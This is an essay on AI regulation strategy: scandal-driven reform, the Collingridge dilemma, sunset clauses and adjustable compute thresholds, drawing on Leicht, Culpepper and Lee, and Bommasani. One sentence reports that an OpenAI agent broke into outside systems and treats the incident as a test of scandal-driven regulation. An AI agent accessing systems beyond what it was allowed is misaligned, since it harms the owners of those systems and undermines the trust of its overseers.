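*contra leicht on ai pauses* argues that a movement against AI is coming anyway, so safety advocates should join and steer it. Leicht, in reply, agrees that the movement is coming but doubts that advocates could steer it precisely enough. He fears they would have enough influence to popularise a pause but not to make it international, and he thinks a unilateral pause would do more harm than good. His critic thinks the advocates' influence is unlikely to fall in so narrow a range. The two disagree about how much a small group can shape a large coalition, and neither has evidence that measures this.

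Leicht also says that supporters of regulation are no longer like small charities fighting big tobacco, because they have funding, good proposals and allies in government. Lobbying filings give some reason to doubt this, since they show that business still does most of the AI lobbying in Washington.

### Scandals and business power

Culpepper's theory of quiet politics holds that business loses power as public attention rises. In their later book *Billionaire Backlash*, he and the political scientist Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals can get the public involved by turning vague discontent into anger that lobbyists can't overcome. They use experiments to show that scandals change opinions and case histories to show that opinions then change laws.

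For the main experiment in *Banklash* (2024), Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2020. About 17,500 returned for a second survey, in which each person read one of eight news-style articles, chosen at random. Five of the articles covered a real scandal at a national bank, such as Wells Fargo's treatment of its American customers. One gave a plain account, two added comments from a left-wing or right-wing party, one blamed close ties between banks and regulators, and one focused on a victim. A control group read about an ordinary company, such as Office Depot. Participants then responded to six statements, including one that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5.

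The scandal articles raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or 13% to 17% of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move an average reader from the 50th percentile of support to about the 55th or 57th. The shift is small, but it came from a single article, and a real scandal produces hundreds. The victim's story had about the same effect as the plain account, which surprised Lee. According to the project's report on CORDIS, the EU's site for research results, the articles raised support by making readers angry.

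The researchers repeated the test later in 2020 with different scandals. The overall effect fell to 0.06, and they found none in the United States, Germany or Switzerland. They attribute this to the heated American election campaign, the article used in Germany, and Swiss people's higher trust in banks. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. The American article in the repeat was about Goldman Sachs, the bank at the centre of the book's leading case. Participants also gave their opinions soon after reading, so the results don't show whether anyone would still be angry by the next election.

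In that leading case, Senate Republicans were blocking the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis. On 27 April 2010 Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about emails in which staff called an investment they were selling to clients a "shitty deal". The Republicans soon stopped blocking the bill, and it became law within three months. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of the book, quotes the book's point that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill, only about how much opposing it would hurt them politically.

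The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, was rescued in a similar way. By 2 June 2013 its draft had attracted more than 3,000 amendments, and the member of the European Parliament in charge of it was in despair. Four days later, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. The Parliament passed the bill in March 2014 with ten votes against.

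In both cases the drafters had a bill ready when the scandal broke, as Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect and as Leicht recommends for issues that are bound to attract public attention. Culpepper thinks the United States missed its chance after Snowden because the Obama administration's privacy bill wasn't ready until public anger had faded and companies had weakened it.

Other scandals changed little. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation, Prospect reports. In 2015, reporters revealed that Exxon's scientists had accurately modelled global warming decades earlier, but this had no visible effect on American climate policy. Culpepper and Lee think scandals have the most effect on subjects that voters know they don't understand, whereas people made up their minds about climate change long ago. That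 alone doesn't explain FTX, because voters didn't understand cryptocurrency either, so they also point to partisan news coverage.

They chose these cases to learn how scandals can produce reform. In Grossmann's interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026), Lee accepts that the average effect across all scandals might not be very big. Prospect objects that the book's best examples are at least ten years old and that news audiences have become more divided since.

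Some of this evidence also supports Leicht. Culpepper and colleagues cite the legal scholar Roberta Romano, who calls it an "iron law" that after a crisis, American financial rules pass quickly and with too little information. Culpepper told Grossmann that such rules tend to overcorrect before companies gradually weaken them. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from some Dodd-Frank requirements, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

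Culpepper also predicted in the interview, published in April 2026, that an AI scandal would come and bring "big AI regulation". OpenAI's disclosure in July that one of its agents had broken into outside systems was an early test of that prediction, but by early December Congress had passed no major frontier AI law. Dodd-Frank passed sooner after Levin's hearing, although its sponsors already had a nearly finished bill. The OpenAI incident may also have been too technical to be the kind of scandal he meant.

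### Whether windows close

In the California report on frontier AI, which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Bommasani and colleagues use history to argue that the chance to set good rules may not last. Their first case is the security of the early internet. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that most operating systems were too disorganised to secure. Governments kept responding to individual incidents, and by the time the internet had become commercial, its flaws were effectively locked in.

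Their tobacco case starts in the 1950s, when researchers linked smoking to lung cancer. The first federal rule, in 1966, required each packet to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that wording and fought a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. Federal law then overrode stronger state measures. The companies hid what they knew until lawsuits forced them to disclose it, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

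In the third case, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps, but energy companies publicly stressed uncertainty for decades. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders should check what AI companies say about their own risks.

The tobacco history doesn't fit well with the argument for acting early. The government acted early, but its weak rule prevented stronger ones, so timing mattered less than who shaped the text. Bommasani and colleagues also list seat belts as a success, but American regulators didn't require them until the 1960s, when cars had been common for decades.

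California's more recent experience suggests that a missed chance to regulate frontier AI can be recovered. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) expected the bill's opponents to be more effective next time, but Newsom signed SB 53 about a year after the veto. SB 53 was milder than the vetoed bill, so the opponents may have won on content.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. In the early twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission on motor cars worried mostly about the dust they raised on unpaved roads. By the time people know the harm, industries and habits have grown up around the technology and changing it is expensive. Callander describes a political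 version of this problem, in which a growing industry learns to lobby. Collingridge's problem would remain even without lobbyists, because customers and other businesses would still have to adapt to any change.

To decide whether to act early, legislators need to know how likely the harm is and how likely they are to pick the right fix. As a made-up example, suppose a safety fix costs companies $1 million now or $10 million later, and there is a 30% chance that the harm is real. Leaving aside any damage in the meantime, waiting costs 0.3 × 10 = $3 million on average. Acting now costs $1 million, plus $10 million later if the harm is real and the early rule required the wrong fix. If half of early rules require the wrong fix, acting now costs 1 + (0.3 × 0.5 × 10) = $2.5 million on average, less than waiting. If 80% do, it costs $3.4 million, and waiting is cheaper.

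Leicht's 2024 article is mainly about rules that come too soon. He argued that safety advocates had used the attention after ChatGPT to seek rules for models that didn't exist yet. Companies saw the paperwork immediately, while the benefit was preventing a disaster that might never happen. He also thought that early warnings about AI and engineered diseases had gone beyond the evidence and cost the advocates credibility. He would have preferred to spend the period building institutions such as the AI safety institutes, government bodies that develop expertise on advanced models.

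The evidence on AI and disease changed quickly. By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that one OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. Legislators who waited for proof in December 2024 would have had much more evidence six months later. This suggests that the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma may be short for AI.

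Late changes aren't always difficult. Texas began requiring state authorisation for driverless vehicles eight years after allowing them without it. A permit or a seat belt can be added to something that already works. Fixing the internet's protocols was harder because it meant changing machines that all had to keep communicating with each other, and Collingridge's argument applies best to cases like this. He recommended choosing options that people can easily correct if they prove wrong.

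### Sunset clauses

Schiff (2026) writes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that companies want stable definitions, but stable rules become outdated. Generative AI, for example, surprised EU officials who had worked on AI for years. Schiff expected major changes to become harder once the AI Act was law, but the EU amended it within two years, mostly to delay or lighten its requirements.

A sunset clause, like the one senators proposed for Section 230, makes a law expire unless Congress renews it. The 41 senators who could normally block the law's repeal can block its renewal instead. A sunset would therefore help companies that dislike reporting AI accidents if it applied to a reporting requirement, and would help the states if it applied to a ban on state AI laws.

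Congress has often renewed temporary laws as a matter of routine. In 1998 it barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016, through a clause in a customs bill. The limit on nuclear companies' liability was also meant to be temporary and is still in force.

Some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 became permanent, while others eventually expired. Congress set 16 of them to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 permanent in 2006 and kept extending the others. After Snowden's leaks, it used the next deadline, in 2015, to end the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2020 the remaining temporary powers lapsed because Congress and the president couldn't agree on a renewal.

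Opponents can also win by waiting. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. It let the ban expire in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans supported the ban.

States have tried sunsets more systematically. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, which closes agencies unless legislators review and renew them. About 35 states followed within a few years, but by 1990 roughly a third had repealed or suspended their programmes, partly because the reviews took so much time. Texas kept its programme and has abolished dozens of agencies, though most agencies it reviews continue with some changes.

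Well-known examples can't show how often sunset clauses lead to real reconsideration, because routine renewals get little notice. In the surveillance case, though, the 2006 and 2015 deadlines both forced a vote, and the main difference in 2015 was that the public had learned what the powers allowed. Without similar public attention, an AI rule with a sunset clause might simply be renewed.

Some campaigners have tried to make rules hard to weaken, rather than letting them expire. After California passed a privacy law in 2018, companies began trying to weaken it. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had pushed for the law, put a stronger version on the 2020 ballot, and about 56% of voters approved it. Culpepper told Grossmann that legislators may strengthen the new version but not weaken it. That restriction protects a rule from lobbying, but it also makes a mistake hard to undo.

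### Reviews and adjustable thresholds

A mandatory review is milder than a sunset clause because the rule stays in force if nobody acts on the findings. The review can also come at the wrong time. The EU's 2019 copyright directive set its review for no earlier than June 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release started the argument over training data. Companies' complaints and missing standards led to the 2026 changes to the AI Act, well before the act's scheduled general review.

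Bommasani and colleagues prefer rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to publish safety information and report accidents. A reporting rule is useful even if legislators misjudged the danger, because they can learn from the reports what to change. It is also easier to correct than a rule about how companies must build their models.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommend thresholds that officials can adjust. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model would cross a threshold set at ten times the largest existing model in about 1.7 years (log 10 ÷ log 4). Changing the number may not be enough, since developers increasingly improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want officials to be able to replace the measure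 itself.

The Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law, while under SB 53 a California agency can only recommend changes to the legislature. Delegated powers can work quickly. The US Commerce Department, for example, revised its export-control test for chips within about a year. But even fewer voters follow decisions made this way, and the department doesn't have to ask for public comments before issuing most export rules.
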